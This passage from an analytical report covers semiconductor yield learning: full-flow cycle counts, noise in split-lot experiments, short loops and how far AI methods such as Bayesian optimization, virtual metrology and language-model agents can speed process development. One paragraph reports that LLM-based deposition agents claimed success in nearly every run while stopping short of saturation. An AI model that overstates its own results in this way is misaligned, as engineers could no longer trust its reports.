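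The number of sequential cycles is therefore the length of the longest chain of decisions in which each needs the previous one's full-flow result. With more wafers and engineers, a company can run more experiments in parallel at each step, and may learn more from each one, but it waits just as long for the result. Nobody outside the companies can see this chain, and Chiang's count is probably the closest thing to a description of one.

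### The range for each end point

The table lists the estimates. The calendar figures assume 18 to 36 months from first silicon to volume production. The halving figures assume a D0 of 3 to 10 at first silicon and 0.6 to 1 halvings per cycle early on.

| End point | Calendar, 120-day cycles | Calendar, 80-day cycles | Halvings of D0 | Likely range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of volume production | 5–9 | 7–14 | 5–10 | 5–10 |
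| D0 of about 0.1 | 5–11 | 8–17 | 7–12 | 7–12 |

The likely range leaves out the highest calendar figures because they require both a slow node and fast wafers. They are also calculated as if every pass through the fab waited for the one before, which Chiang's account suggests makes them too high. His figure of six falls near the lower end of the range for volume production. A number that low is plausible even though today's processes have about three times as many layers, because longer cycles leave less time for extra cycles and engineers now run more of the work in parallel.

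The number of yield learning cycles completed by the start of volume production depends most on the date of first silicon. Moving that date from 18 to 36 months before volume production doubles the count, while shortening the cycle from 120 to 80 days raises it by half. A company could settle the question by publishing the date of its first silicon.

For a mature process, the count depends more on what "mature" means. If TechSpot is right about 18A, Intel needed 22 months, or between five and six cycles, to cut D0 from 0.40 to about 0.1. But Intel's target is a yield that supports strong margins by the end of 2027, which also requires it to deal with chips that work but miss their specification. The end of 2027 is 39 months, or about ten cycles, after Intel published the 0.40 figure in September 2024, and it had already completed other cycles by then. By that standard, 18A will probably have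 needed more than 12 cycles, unless Intel reaches its target well ahead of schedule.

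## What limits how much one cycle can teach?

The number of cycles a node needs depends on how much engineers learn from each one. On TSMC's published curves, a cycle reduced defect density (D0) by 25% to 30%, even though a large fab can run dozens of experiments at once. Engineers learn little from many experiments because yield varies so much between wafers that small improvements are hard to see. Other experiments can't reveal a fault because a larger fault hides it or it is too rare to show up in a few lots.

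### How often split-lot experiments give the wrong answer

Wafers that go through the same steps at the same settings still have different yields. Bohn (1995), in *Noise and Learning in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, measured how badly this noise interferes with split lots. He used counts of good chips on every wafer in ordinary production lots from four American fabs owned by one company and a fifth fab run by a foreign subcontractor.

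Bohn worked with the logarithm of yield because a process change tends to multiply yield by a constant. On this scale, the standard deviation between wafers can be read roughly as a percentage of average yield. Within a lot, it averaged 9% in the least noisy data and 39% in the noisiest. Engineers told Bohn that most improvements after a process's first year were much smaller than this variation, raising yield by 0.5% to 3%.

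Bohn then simulated experiments with a bootstrap, a method that draws artificial samples from real data. He drew 12 wafers from one lot to represent a new setting and 12 from the same lot to represent the old one. The fab had made all these wafers in the same way, so any difference between the two averages was noise. He repeated this 600 times for each set of data and added a fixed amount to the differences to represent a real improvement. The simulated engineer adopted the new setting whenever it had the higher average. Because there were only two choices, a coin toss would be wrong half the time.

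| True improvement in yield | Wafers per setting | Missed, least noisy data | Missed, noisiest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12 | 37.5% | 47% |
| 3% | 12 | 18.5% | 40.5% |
| 10% | 12 | 2.5% | 22.5% |
| 10% | 3 | 6.5% | 34% |

The rule treats gains and losses alike, so the same percentages give the chance of adopting a harmful change. In the noisiest fab, engineers would have accepted about 40% of changes that lowered yield by 3%. They could require a new setting to outperform the old one by a clear margin, but then they would miss even more of the good ones.

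A second paper, *The impact of process noise on VLSI process improvement* (1995), put the lost learning at between 10% and more than 100% of what an experiment could teach in theory. A loss above 100% presumably means that wrong decisions did more harm than the right ones did good.

The error rates are too old to apply to a current node, and they were probably too low even for their time. Bohn used production lots, but experimental lots need special handling, and one person he interviewed estimated that fabs made mistakes on up to a third of them. The engineer who supplied one fab's data had also picked lots that lost few wafers. Variation between wafers is still a problem, since Intel was reportedly dealing with it on 18A until mid-2026.

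Noise also depends on how a company runs its fab. The subcontractor and one of the American fabs made the same product with the same process. The subcontractor's noise was 10% before it had qualified the product, while the American fab's was 20% after a year and a half of production. Two years later, the American fab had reduced its noise to 9%. Because noise is usually worst early on, when engineers have the most to learn, Bohn suggested that a fab initially prioritize reducing noise over raising yield if the two conflict.

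### How small a difference one lot can detect

Suppose the yields of individual wafers have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. At an average yield of 50%, that is 20% noise, near the middle of Bohn's range. Engineers split a lot of 25 wafers in two and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, with a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is none. The smallest difference they can reliably detect is

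δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ × √(2 / n)

where σ is the standard deviation and n is the number of wafers per setting. The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% and the 80%. With 12 or 13 wafers per setting, δ is about 11 points.

At a D0 of 0.33, a 1 cm² chip yields 72%, and a typical cycle on TSMC's curves would raise that to about 79%. A single split lot with this much noise couldn't reliably detect that gain, let alone the part due to one fix.

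Detecting a difference of 3 points takes about 174 wafers per setting, or 14 lots in total. Detecting 1 point takes about 125 lots. The number of wafers needed grows with the square of the noise, so halving the noise helps as much as running four times as many wafers. In Bohn's data, the least noisy fab needed 41 lots to have a 90% chance of recognizing a 1% improvement, and the noisiest needed 630. Another fab needed 148, more than seven weeks of output for a product that runs at 20 lots a week.

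Testing more settings in one lot makes each answer less reliable. If engineers divide a lot among six settings, each gets only about four wafers, and the smallest difference they can detect between any two settings rises to 20 points. A fab that tries 500 settings this way over two years gets far fewer than 500 reliable answers.

A factorial design avoids some of this trade-off. To test three changes at once, engineers can run three wafers at each of the eight combinations of old and new settings, for 24 wafers in all. Each change is present on 12 wafers and absent from 12, so engineers can test all three about as precisely as they could test one alone with the same lot. They can also see whether the changes affect one another. The design requires more special handling, which creates more chances for a mistake. Bohn recommended factorial designs, but when he visited fabs, he saw engineers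 use statistical methods rarely and inconsistently. When he returned later, awareness of these methods was growing.

### What short loops gain and what they miss

Engineers can also avoid much of the noise by measuring the effect of a fix before the chips are finished. Bohn and Lapré (2011), in *Accelerated Learning by Experimentation*, give the example of a process with 30 layers, each taking two days, in which something in layer 10 makes the chips too slow. The engineers take a production lot that has just finished layer 9, which saves them 18 days, then apply the proposed fix to 14 wafers and process another 10 the old way. Waiting for finished chips would take another 42 days, and the result would include the variation from all 30 layers. If they can measure the effect on a test structure right after layer 10, they have an answer within days.

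The measurement is also much less noisy. If all 30 layers contribute equally and independently to the variation, each layer accounts for a thirtieth of the variance, so its standard deviation is 18% of the total. The smallest detectable effect in the earlier example would fall from 11 points to 2. This assumes the measurement predicts yield perfectly, so the real gain would be smaller.

According to Bohn and Lapré, engineers need to know what causes the problem, be able to measure that cause accurately in one layer, and be confident that the fix won't interact with later steps. The last condition is the hardest to check. Bohn counted about 1,000 control variables in early-1990s processes, and a similar number of environmental ones. A thousand variables form almost 500,000 pairs. Most pairs probably don't matter, but engineers can't test them all to find out which do.

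Engineers get limited help from theory. *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies in the Semiconductor Manufacturing Industry* (Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery, 1996) described many process steps as resting on art and know-how rather than science. A new node often combines a machine and a recipe, neither of which engineers fully understand. They can now simulate some of the interactions, but only those they understand well enough to model.

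Simplified experiments can slow learning. Bohn and Lapré report that when the steel wire maker Bekaert applied results from its central laboratories in its factories, the factories learned more slowly on average. The laboratories were too different from the production lines, where the four main stages strongly affected one another. Bekaert therefore did most of its experiments on a full production line set aside for learning.

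Chipmakers deal with this risk by checking the first production lots that include a change. If the results differ from those of the short loop, the engineers have misunderstood how the test structure relates to the finished chip. Short loops can still eliminate many bad ideas before they take up a full-flow cycle.

### Faults that hide other faults

In the fabs that Leachman surveyed, engineers couldn't see wiring problems until they had fixed the transistors. This was partly because yield is the product of the chances of surviving each kind of fault. Suppose 20% of chips survive the transistor faults and 80% survive the wiring faults, so the yield is 16%. Halving the wiring losses would raise the yield to only 18%. If 90% of chips survived the transistor faults, the same repair would raise the yield from 72% to 81%.

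The relative gain is 12.5% in both cases, so the repair would be equally easy to detect if the noise were always the same percentage of yield. But transistor faults that kill four chips in five usually vary a lot between wafers too, and that variation can hide the improvement in the wiring. Also, only the fifth of chips with working transistors provide evidence of whether the wiring works.

Charles Weber's MIT doctoral thesis, *Rapid learning in high velocity environments* (2003), describes the same pattern. In its model of a process's life cycle, performance depends on the most limiting part of the system. Engineers work on that part until another becomes the limit, then turn to that one. Weber expected this kind of learning to come in bursts, so engineers may still be learning when the yield curve is flat. They may be fixing faults whose removal will visibly raise yield only once a larger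 fault is gone.

Separate test structures reduce the problem. For example, a long wire between two pads can reveal a break even if no transistors work. But these structures only help with faults that engineers thought to test for.

One possible cause can also hide another in the production records. *Yield Modeling Rule Ensembles* (2007) gives a small example with five good and five bad results and four variables, such as which of two machines handled a step. One variable separates good from bad perfectly, and another gets nine of the ten right. A decision tree, which repeatedly splits data on the most informative variable, uses the first and leaves out the second. Without the first, the tree uses the second and is almost as accurate.

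With only ten results, the second variable could easily be the real cause. Better analysis of the same records can produce a list of possible causes that includes both variables, but it may not show which one is responsible. Running a split lot, with half the wafers going through each of the suspected machines, can show which it is, but it takes another cycle.

### Late, rare and temporary faults

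According to KLA (2018), which makes inspection equipment, engineers may detect a defect many steps after the one that caused it, sometimes because later steps have made it easier to see. To trace such defects, engineers scan a bare wafer, run it through a single machine and scan it again. Any new defects must have come from that machine. This test is quick, but it can't reveal faults that occur only on a patterned surface or on top of particular films.

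If only the final test reveals a fault, the fab keeps repeating it until the first affected wafers reach that test. In an 80-layer process at 1.5 days per layer, a wafer with a fault at layer 10 needs another 105 days to get there. A fab that starts one experimental lot a week will have put about 15 more lots through the faulty step by then. The fault makes the results from those lots harder to interpret, and some of the experiments may need repeating.

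Engineers need many wafers to detect a rare fault. To have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, they need about three wafers divided by the fraction of wafers it affects. If it affects one wafer in 200, they need about 600 wafers, or 24 lots of 25. At one experimental lot a week, that takes almost half a year, while a fab that starts 6,000 wafers a month starts that many in three days. Seeing the fault once may still not be enough to identify its cause. The need for so many wafers supports TSMC's view that production volume drives defect reduction.

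Machines also change between cycles as their parts wear, their chambers get dirty and technicians service them. At one of Bohn's fabs, ten lots of the same product that finished in the same week had different average yields and different spreads in yield between wafers. A statistical test gave a probability below 0.005% that all ten lots shared the same underlying spread.

Variation between lots is the main reason for splitting a lot instead of comparing a new lot with an old one. Suppose average yields vary between lots with a standard deviation of 5 points, in addition to the 10 points between wafers. Comparing a full lot at the new setting with a full lot at the old one can reliably detect only differences of at least 21 points. A split lot could detect a difference of 11 points with half as many wafers. Adding wafers to the two full lots barely helps, because most of the error comes from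 the difference between the lots.

Changes after a split-lot experiment can make its results outdated. If finding the best setting for an etching machine takes four months, that setting may no longer be the best one for the machine's current condition.

### Measuring what a cycle teaches

Fabs spend heavily on inspection, testing and analysis tools, but the tools do such different things that it is hard to decide which are worth the money. In *Comparative assessment of yield learning tools using information theory* (1999), Weber, Sankaran and colleagues proposed comparing them by how much data reduction each achieves per experimental cycle and per unit of time. In a later version, *Quantifying the value of ownership of yield analysis technologies* (2002), they called data reduction "information extraction".

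Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If N causes of a fault are equally likely, and a result narrows them down to M, it provides

I = log2(N / M)

bits of information. Finding one cause among 1,024 takes 10 bits. Suppose a full-flow cycle of 140 days cuts the list from 1,024 to 64, and a short loop of 10 days cuts it in half. The full-flow cycle provides 4 bits and the short loop only 1, but per day the short loop provides 3.5 times as much. The time to find a cause depends on the second measure, as long as there are further short loops that can each halve the list again.

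The same approach shows how much noise reduces the information from experiments like Bohn's. If a change is equally likely to raise or lower yield by 3%, an experiment with no errors provides 1 bit. An experiment with an error rate of 18.5%, as in his least noisy data, provides 0.31 bits, and one with an error rate of 40.5%, as in his noisiest, provides 0.03 bits. Two fabs that run the same split lot for the same number of days can therefore differ about twelvefold in how much they learn.

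Weber and colleagues compared four tools:

| Tool | What it narrows down | When the results arrive |
|---|---|---|
| Electrical testing | Which chips or test structures fail, and how | Partway through the process and at the end |
| Automatic defect classification | What type of defect an inspection machine has found | After each inspection |
| Spatial signature analysis | Whether defects form a known pattern, such as a scratch or a ring | After an inspection or the final test |
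| Wafer position analysis | At which step the order of the wafers matches their yields | Mostly after the final test |

Wafer position analysis relies on the order of the wafers changing between steps. If good and bad wafers alternate only when sorted by their order at one etch step, engineers have good reason to suspect a machine with two chambers at that step.

Defect classification should provide a lot of information per unit of time, since its results arrive while the wafers are still in the fab. But it can't show which defects kill chips, which requires electrical tests. The value of a tool therefore depends on what else the fab uses. A second tool adds no information if it points to the same 64 suspects as the first, but if it rules out different ones, the information from the two can nearly add up. Weber and colleagues therefore went on to compare combinations of the four tools, separately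 for development and volume production. The best combination may differ between the two because wafer position analysis, for instance, needs enough wafers for a pattern to stand out from the noise.

### Deliberate experiments and production volume

Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that the learning curve in chipmaking came from deliberate efforts to raise yield and reduce cost, not as an incidental by-product of volume. Economists often plot cost or yield against the total number of units a factory has made, which leaves out those efforts. Bohn and Lapré's data from one chip company are consistent with this finding, since the amount of production needed to raise yield by 10 percentage points varied by a factor of more than 20. They attribute the range partly to better systems for experiments and observation, knowledge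 carried over from other products, and differences in the resources available for experiments.

TSMC's claim about volume is compatible with this. High volume exposes rare faults and provides large samples at almost no extra cost, but engineers still have to find the cause and test a fix. Because a fab tries to keep its settings constant, even a large sample of production data contains little about how a very different setting would work. When two variables change together, as in the decision tree example, the data may not show which one matters. Bohn and Lapré note that engineers may find the source of a temporary problem from production data alone, but always test the solution in a controlled experiment before returning the machine to production.

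Hatch and Mowery also found that companies lose some of what they have learned when they move a process from development to manufacturing, because part of that knowledge applies only where they acquired it. Companies introduced new processes more successfully if they had dedicated development facilities, located them close to the production fab and used the same equipment in both. TSMC's efforts to match machines and recipes across its N2 fabs follow the same logic. A new process can also slow learning on older ones by drawing engineers away from them.

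*Yield learning and the sources of profitability in semiconductor manufacturing and process development* (Weber, 2002) presents a numerical model in which the rate of yield learning affects profit more than any other factor. In the model, starting production earlier, adding capacity, lowering the final fault density and shrinking the chip all give diminishing returns.

The learning rate affects profit so strongly because most of a fab's costs are fixed. Suppose two fabs start the same number of wafers and both raise yield steadily from 30% to 80%, one in 12 months and the other in 24. Over the two years, their average yields are 67.5% and 55%, so the faster fab makes 23% more good chips. If the price stays constant and each fab needs an average yield of 50% to cover its costs, the faster one earns 3.5 times as much profit. Starting production earlier is worth less if it mainly means processing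 more wafers while yield is still low.

Weber's model also suggested that preparation early in development is the key to successful yield learning. This creates a conflict over capacity, since every experimental lot takes the place of one the fab could sell. Bohn and Lapré cite a model by Terwiesch and Bohn in which, under some conditions, a fab should run only experiments at first and only production later. In practice, they say, fabs start with only experiments, then limit them to a quota of perhaps 5% of lots, and stop them near the end of a process's life.

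## How much more can AI learn from each cycle?

AI can help engineers tune a single process step with fewer or cheaper experiments, and it can estimate measurements that a fab would otherwise skip or wait for. But none of the published results discussed here shows that AI reduced the number of full-flow cycles a leading-edge node needed. Methods that find the cause of a failure or predict a full-flow result early are the most likely to reduce that number, but the most clearly measured benefits of AI are in other tasks.

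### Lam Research's etching game

*Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023) compared engineers with algorithms in a game. The researchers worked at Lam Research, a US company that makes etching machines. Players had to find a recipe for etching a deep, narrow hole in silicon dioxide by setting 11 parameters, such as pressure, power and gas flow. A simulator turned each recipe into a picture of the hole and six measurements, including its width and the etch rate. Each recipe cost $1,000 for the wafer and its measurement, and each batch of recipes cost another $1,000 for running the machine. Players tried to meet the targets for all six measurements at the lowest total cost.

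Six process engineers with PhDs took part. The three senior engineers spent about half as much as the three junior ones to make the same progress, and the best of them reached the target for $105,000. All six improved quickly at first and then slowed down, because they struggled to meet all the targets at once.

The algorithms used Bayesian optimization, which fits a statistical model to the results so far and uses it to choose the next experiment. For every untried recipe x, the model gives a predicted quality μ(x) and an uncertainty σ(x). One common rule is to try the recipe with the highest value of

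α(x) = μ(x) + √β × σ(x)

where β sets how much the algorithm favours recipes it knows little about. After each result, it updates the model and chooses again.

Kanarik and colleagues ran three algorithms 100 times each without an engineer's help, and only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer. They let one failing attempt continue, and it reached the target at a cost of $739,000. Each attempt began with 32 random recipes because the algorithms knew nothing about etching. If those recipes counted as one batch, they cost $33,000, which left enough money for only 36 more before the total passed $105,000.

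The algorithms did much better when they took over from the best engineer partway through, with the engineer's data and a narrower range of settings to search. If they took over very early, they still lost more often than they won. At the best of the five handover points, the most successful algorithm had a median total cost of $52,000. Handing over later raised the cost again because the engineer's extra recipes added expense without helping the algorithm much.

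This is a good result for cost, but it doesn't show that the combination needed fewer rounds of experiments. The engineers submitted four recipes per batch on average, so $105,000 would pay for about 21 batches. The algorithms submitted one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each. If the engineer spent $20,000 on four batches before handing over, the remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 more, making 20 in all. An extra round hardly matters for a one-day etch test, but it matters a great deal when each round is a full-flow cycle.

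The game also left out much of what makes real experiments difficult. Kanarik and colleagues used a simulator partly to avoid uncontrolled variation in wafers, measurements and machines, the noise that spoils many split-lot experiments. They adjusted the simulator until it matched real etching qualitatively. *Human-Machine Collaboration in Semiconductor Process Development*, the abstract of a later American Physical Society talk on the study, describes the virtual environment as "not precisely predictive".

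Lam Research nevertheless presents the result in its slides as having "reduced chip development costs by 50%". The game covered one of hundreds of process steps, and only in simulation, so it can't support that claim. According to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023), Lam was applying the study's lessons to its own development work. The results of that work would be a better test if Lam published them.

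### Bayesian optimization on real wafers

Bayesian optimization has since worked on real product wafers, though not in a step that makes transistors or wires. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) used it to tune a laser that cuts finished wafers into separate chips. In three passes, the laser opens a trench, cuts through the wafer and repairs the damaged edge. Experts usually need two to four weeks to find good settings for a new product.

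The algorithm had to set 11 parameters while avoiding cracks and other damage. It began with quick optical inspection and added strength tests only after it had found a promising region, because those tests are slow and destroy ten or more chips per recipe. On product wafers, the resulting process matched the chip strength of the experts' process and ran 34% faster. A technician could run the search, and an expert who refined its result increased the speed further.

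This is stronger evidence than the etching game because the materials, machine and measurements were all real. However, the 34% refers to how fast the finished process runs, not how fast the algorithm found it. Dicing also comes after all the wafer processing, so a better recipe can be tested without another pass through the fab.

The two-stage search resembles how chip engineers rule out settings in short loops and save full-flow wafers for the best candidates. An algorithm could help them choose both kinds of experiment. But it can't search a whole process the way it searches one step, because a node gets only about five to ten sequential cycles before volume production, and each lot can compare only a few settings reliably.

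Semiconductor Engineering's *Balancing AI and Engineering Expertise in the Fab* calls the shortage of clean data on a new stack of materials "the little data problem". With so little data, a flexible model tends to memorize the results it has instead of learning a general rule. Engineers typically test only about a hundred recipes for a plasma step, out of possibly trillions, according to Kanarik and colleagues.

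### Predicting measurements from sensor data

A fab measures only a sample of its wafers after most steps, since measuring every wafer would take too long. Virtual metrology estimates the missing measurements from sensor readings of temperature, pressure, gas flow or the light from a plasma, taken during processing. With an estimate for every wafer, engineers may notice a faulty machine before it has processed many more lots.

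The difficulty is that machines change. In *Streaming Virtual Metrology via Lightweight Adaptation under Temporal Distribution Shifts*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at Samsung, tested several models on two recorded datasets from an etch process, one with 899 wafers and the other with 5,798. The models learned from the earliest wafers and predicted a dimension of the etched pattern on later ones. The researchers kept the last 60% of each dataset for a final test.

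They scored the models by R², the share of the variation that the predictions explain. A perfect model scores 1, one that always guesses the average scores 0, and anything worse scores below 0.

| Model | 899 wafers, first test | 899 wafers, final test | 5,798 wafers, first test | 5,798 wafers, final test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model, trained once | 0.13 | −0.60 | −0.48 | −0.61 |
| Transformer neural network, trained once | 0.01 | −0.60 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
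| AdaOTP, updated after each wafer | 0.04 | 0.95 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| GRAPE, the new method, updated after each wafer | 0.19 | 0.96 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

GRAPE's typical error on that dataset was 27% larger in the final test than in the first, even though its R² rose to 0.96. The score rose because the dimension had shifted abruptly, which made its overall spread more than five times as large. A model that follows such a shift explains most of the variation even if it is poor at telling similar wafers apart.

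GRAPE adjusts to the shift by correcting each prediction for recent errors on the same machine and chamber. Without this correction, its final score on the smaller dataset fell to −0.44. In the test, GRAPE also received each wafer's true measurement before predicting the next one. A fab that measures only some wafers, and gets the results late, should expect worse predictions.

For split lots, an R² of about 0.2 is probably more relevant than 0.96, because a shift affects both halves of a lot equally. Suppose the etched dimension accounts for 30% of the variance in yield between wafers, and the model explains 20% of the variance in that dimension. Adjusting for the predictions would then remove 6% of the variance in yield. In the earlier example of a 3-point improvement, engineers would need 164 wafers per setting instead of 174. If they measured the dimension on every wafer, they would need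 122.

*Graph Attention-Based Virtual Metrology for Film Deposition Processes in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Han, Lee and Ko, 2026) predicts the thickness of several film layers from sensor data on production wafers. Han also works at Intel's foundry business. The model was more accurate than the alternatives they tried, and it gives each sensor reading a weight that indicates its contribution to the prediction. The weights were consistent with what engineers know about the process, so they could help engineers decide where to look when a film comes out wrong, but they reflect correlations and don't prove a cause.

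Yield learning would benefit more from predicting how the finished chip will perform. *Forward and Inverse Virtual Metrology for Phototransistor Gain* (2026) attempts a similar prediction for a much simpler device, a light sensor that amplifies its own signal. The paper had data from only about 14 fabrication runs, so the main challenge was to avoid claiming more certainty than the small sample allowed.

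### Tracing a failure to a process step

When a wafer fails its final test, the fab has a record of every machine it went through and any measurements taken along the way. A model can predict the final result from the record up to each step. If the predicted result suddenly worsens after one step, that step may have caused the damage. *Wafer Defect Root Cause Analysis with Partial Trajectory Regression* (2025), a project supported by the Albany NanoTech research fab in New York, uses these partial records. *Cross-Process Defect Attribution using Potential Loss Analysis* (2025) also addresses how to attribute defects when a wafer has been through many processes.

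This analysis could be very valuable because it uses wafers the fab has already made. Narrowing 1,000 possible steps to 10 provides 6.6 bits of information, more than the 4 bits in the earlier example of a full-flow cycle. But no algorithm can separate the effects of two machines that handled exactly the same wafers, so a fab could make its records more useful by deliberately sending wafers from the same lot through different machines.

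Language models can add images and written reports to the analysis. *SemiFA* (2026) describes a system that collects recent alarms and sensor readings from the suspect machine and retrieves the five past defects that look most similar. A model that can read images then ranks the possible causes. It might connect a ring of defects with an alarm about unstable plasma power. *Intelligent Assistants for the Semiconductor Failure Analysis with LLM-Based Planning Agents* (2025) describes using a language model to plan the work of a failure analysis laboratory.

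Past cases are most useful for problems that have happened before, which may be most problems in volume production. But a new transistor design can fail in ways that are not in the database, and the most similar old case may then mislead engineers.

It is also hard to tell whether such a system is right. *WaferSAGE* (2026) asks a model to name likely causes from a wafer map, then scores the answer against a list of terms it must contain or avoid, drawn from a written analysis of the map. A high score therefore shows agreement with that analysis, which could be mistaken. A better test would measure how often the system ranked the true cause near the top for failures whose causes engineers had confirmed by experiment.

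### Replacing wafers with simulation

Lam's simulator evaluated a recipe in less than ten minutes. Kanarik and colleagues used it to try 35,000 random recipes, which would have cost at least $35 million on real wafers. Only about one met the target. When they limited the search to the range that the best engineer had chosen, the share of successful recipes rose roughly 90-fold, from 0.003% to 0.27%. That factor is very uncertain because it rests on a single success in the wider range, but it shows that a well-chosen range can greatly reduce the number of recipes that need to be tried.

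An accurate simulator could provide the same kind of guidance where engineers have no experience. It could also replace most of the experiments, but only if it matched the real process near the target, where tolerances are tight and many effects interact. Kanarik and colleagues expect engineers will always need new data near the target.

Lithography is a better candidate because engineers already use simulation to design masks. They write recipes that control how optical proximity correction reshapes each mask. A recipe has a few dozen lines of general settings and can also have thousands or tens of thousands of lines of rules for particular patterns. A rule that fixes one pattern may spoil another.

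In *VPEvolve*, Li, Dong and colleagues (2026) had a language-model agent edit these recipes. The agent looked at the places that printed worst, changed a general setting or added a local rule, and ran a commercial lithography simulator to see the effect. It then recorded what it had learned and consulted these notes before the next change. Li and colleagues tested it on 20 small pieces of layout, with ten trials for each. The table gives the largest distance between a printed edge and its intended position in each layout, averaged over the layouts for each layer.

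| Method | Transistor gate layer, nm | First metal layer, nm |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 18.3 | 22.1 |
| Bayesian optimization | 17.9 | 21.8 |
| ReAct, the best of the other agents | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| VPEvolve without updates to its notes | 8.1 | 16.1 |
| VPEvolve | 5.4 | 15.7 |

Bayesian optimization did poorly largely because it could adjust only general settings chosen in advance, while the agents could write new rules for individual patterns. The comparison with other agents is fairer because they could make the same kinds of edits as VPEvolve. VPEvolve achieved a large gain on the gate layer but made the printed shapes slightly more sensitive to focus and exposure, within the 2% increase that Li and colleagues allowed.

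The layouts came from an open 45 nm design kit, many generations behind the leading edge. Li and colleagues ran the agent once on each layout. They also kept the lithography model fixed, so the agent could correct only the errors that the model predicted. On a new node, engineers often learn from the first wafers that the model is wrong. Even so, when they remove a printing fault in simulation, they don't have to discover it on finished wafers and fix it with a new mask.

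### Carrying models over from an earlier node

For a new node, a model trained on an earlier one could replace some of the random experiments that Lam's algorithms started with. Kanarik and colleagues named this kind of transfer as a topic for future research. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) describes a related approach to plasma etching that uses a few new trials to guide the search and leaves the existing model unchanged.

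How much learning can carry over depends partly on how similar the processes are. According to *Event-Driven Reinforcement Learning Enables Long-Horizon Control in Semiconductor Fabrication* (2026), products of the same technology share about 90% of their process flow, and products of different technologies share about 50%. These figures describe products in general, so two successive nodes may share more or less. Old models are least useful for the steps that differ, which are also likely to cause most of the new problems.

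Choi and colleagues found that models trained only once did badly on later wafers from the same etch process, which suggests that even an unchanged step needs new data. A model from an earlier node is therefore at best a useful starting point that engineers have to keep correcting with new measurements.

### Agents that bring knowledge of their own

Language models may be able to take over part of the expert's role in Lam's game, because they are trained on text about chemistry and manufacturing. Yanguas-Gil (2026), in *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models*, tested this with an AI agent on simulated atomic layer deposition, which builds a film by exposing a surface to two gases in turn. Longer exposure adds more material until the surface is saturated. The agent had to find exposure times just long enough to nearly saturate the surface.

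Agents based on OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 models needed about 5 to 26 trial depositions on average. This is fewer than the 32 random recipes Lam's algorithms started with, but the agents' task was much easier, with two settings instead of 11. The agents reasoned correctly about saturation and reported success in nearly every run.

In some of those successes, the agents stopped too early. When they started with exposures far too short for a slow process, o3 stopped at an average of 92% of full growth and GPT-5 at 86%. Repeated runs of the same task also gave noticeably different settings. Engineers who use such an agent need an independent test of whether it has finished.

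A leading-edge process would be a harder test, because much of the relevant knowledge is secret or doesn't exist yet. *Advanced processes have no ready-made answers, says TSMC's COO* (Chen, 2026) reports on a September 2026 forum where Y.J. Mii, TSMC's co-chief operating officer, discussed how reliable AI is for making decisions. If Mii is right that there are no ready-made answers, an agent can use what it has read to suggest experiments, but it still needs their results.

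### Which methods could save a full-flow cycle?

The table grades the studies by how close their tests came to real yield learning.

| Study | Task | Tested on | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kanarik and colleagues | Tune an etch recipe | Simulation of one step | Six engineers |
| Yanguas-Gil | Tune a deposition recipe | Simulation of one step | The simulator's full growth |
| Li and colleagues | Correct mask shapes | Simulation of one step at a time | Seven other methods |
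| Choi and colleagues | Predict an etched dimension | Recorded wafers, one step | Seven other models |
| Han and colleagues | Predict film thickness | Recorded wafers, one step | Other models |
| Leeftink and colleagues | Tune laser dicing | Real wafers, one step | Experts' settings |

None of these tests covered a whole flow. Company announcements can't show AI's effect on a whole flow either, because faster progress on a node has many possible causes. For example, Shilov (2026) reported in *TSMC confirms significant yield and performance improvements in A14 update* that A14 was progressing faster than N2 had at the same stage. AI may have contributed, but A14 also benefits from TSMC's experience with gate-all-around transistors on N2.

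A company could measure the effect of AI without developing the same node twice. Before each full-flow lot finishes, engineers could record the AI's prediction and the decision they would make from it. Once the results arrive, they could count how often the results led to the same decision. Each match in a chain of dependent decisions is a wait they might have avoided.

Better diagnosis should reduce the number of cycles because a fix for the wrong cause wastes one. Suppose a node needs six successful fixes, one after another. If engineers identify the right cause 70% of the time, they will need 8.6 cycles on average, compared with 6.7 if they identify it 90% of the time. This assumes that every wrong diagnosis uses up a full cycle and that the next attempt has the same chance of success. The reduction would be smaller if engineers can already test several suspected causes in one lot, because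 the right cause then only has to be among them.

Simulation can also save cycles if it removes layout faults before the first wafers are made, and knowledge from an earlier node can too if it prevents a repeated mistake. Tuning a single step mainly improves short loops. It saves a full-flow cycle only when a poor setting would otherwise have gone unnoticed until the final test.

Predicting final yield from a partly finished wafer could save the most time, since engineers could make some decisions without waiting for the remaining layers. But a model needs data from finished wafers made with the same process to learn how early measurements relate to final yield. Few such wafers exist early in a node's development, and each major process change makes the older ones less relevant.

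## Would learning more per cycle save more time than running cycles faster?

AI could reduce the number of full-flow cycles a node needs or the time engineers spend on analysis between them, and a fab can also run each cycle faster. For the same percentage reduction, cutting the number of cycles saves more time than cutting either fab time or analysis time alone, because each avoided cycle saves both. But fabs have already shown that they can shorten cycles, and nobody has yet shown that AI can reduce the number needed on a leading-edge node.

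### A simple time model

The time a node takes to mature is roughly

T = N × (F + A)

where N is the number of sequential cycles, F is the days each cycle spends in the fab, and A is the days for testing, analysis, the decision and any new mask. Suppose a node needs six cycles, near the low end of the five to ten estimated for reaching volume production. If each takes 90 days in the fab, which is fairly quick, and 30 days afterwards, which is slow, the total is 720 days, or about two years.

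| Case | N | F | A | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 6 | 90 | 30 | 720 |
| Instant analysis | 6 | 90 | 0 | 540 |
| Half the factory time | 6 | 45 | 30 | 450 |
| Half as many cycles | 3 | 90 | 30 | 360 |
| Fastest cycles | 6 | 30 | 5 | 210 |
| Fewest cycles | 2 | 90 | 5 | 190 |
| Fewest and fastest cycles | 2 | 30 | 5 | 70 |

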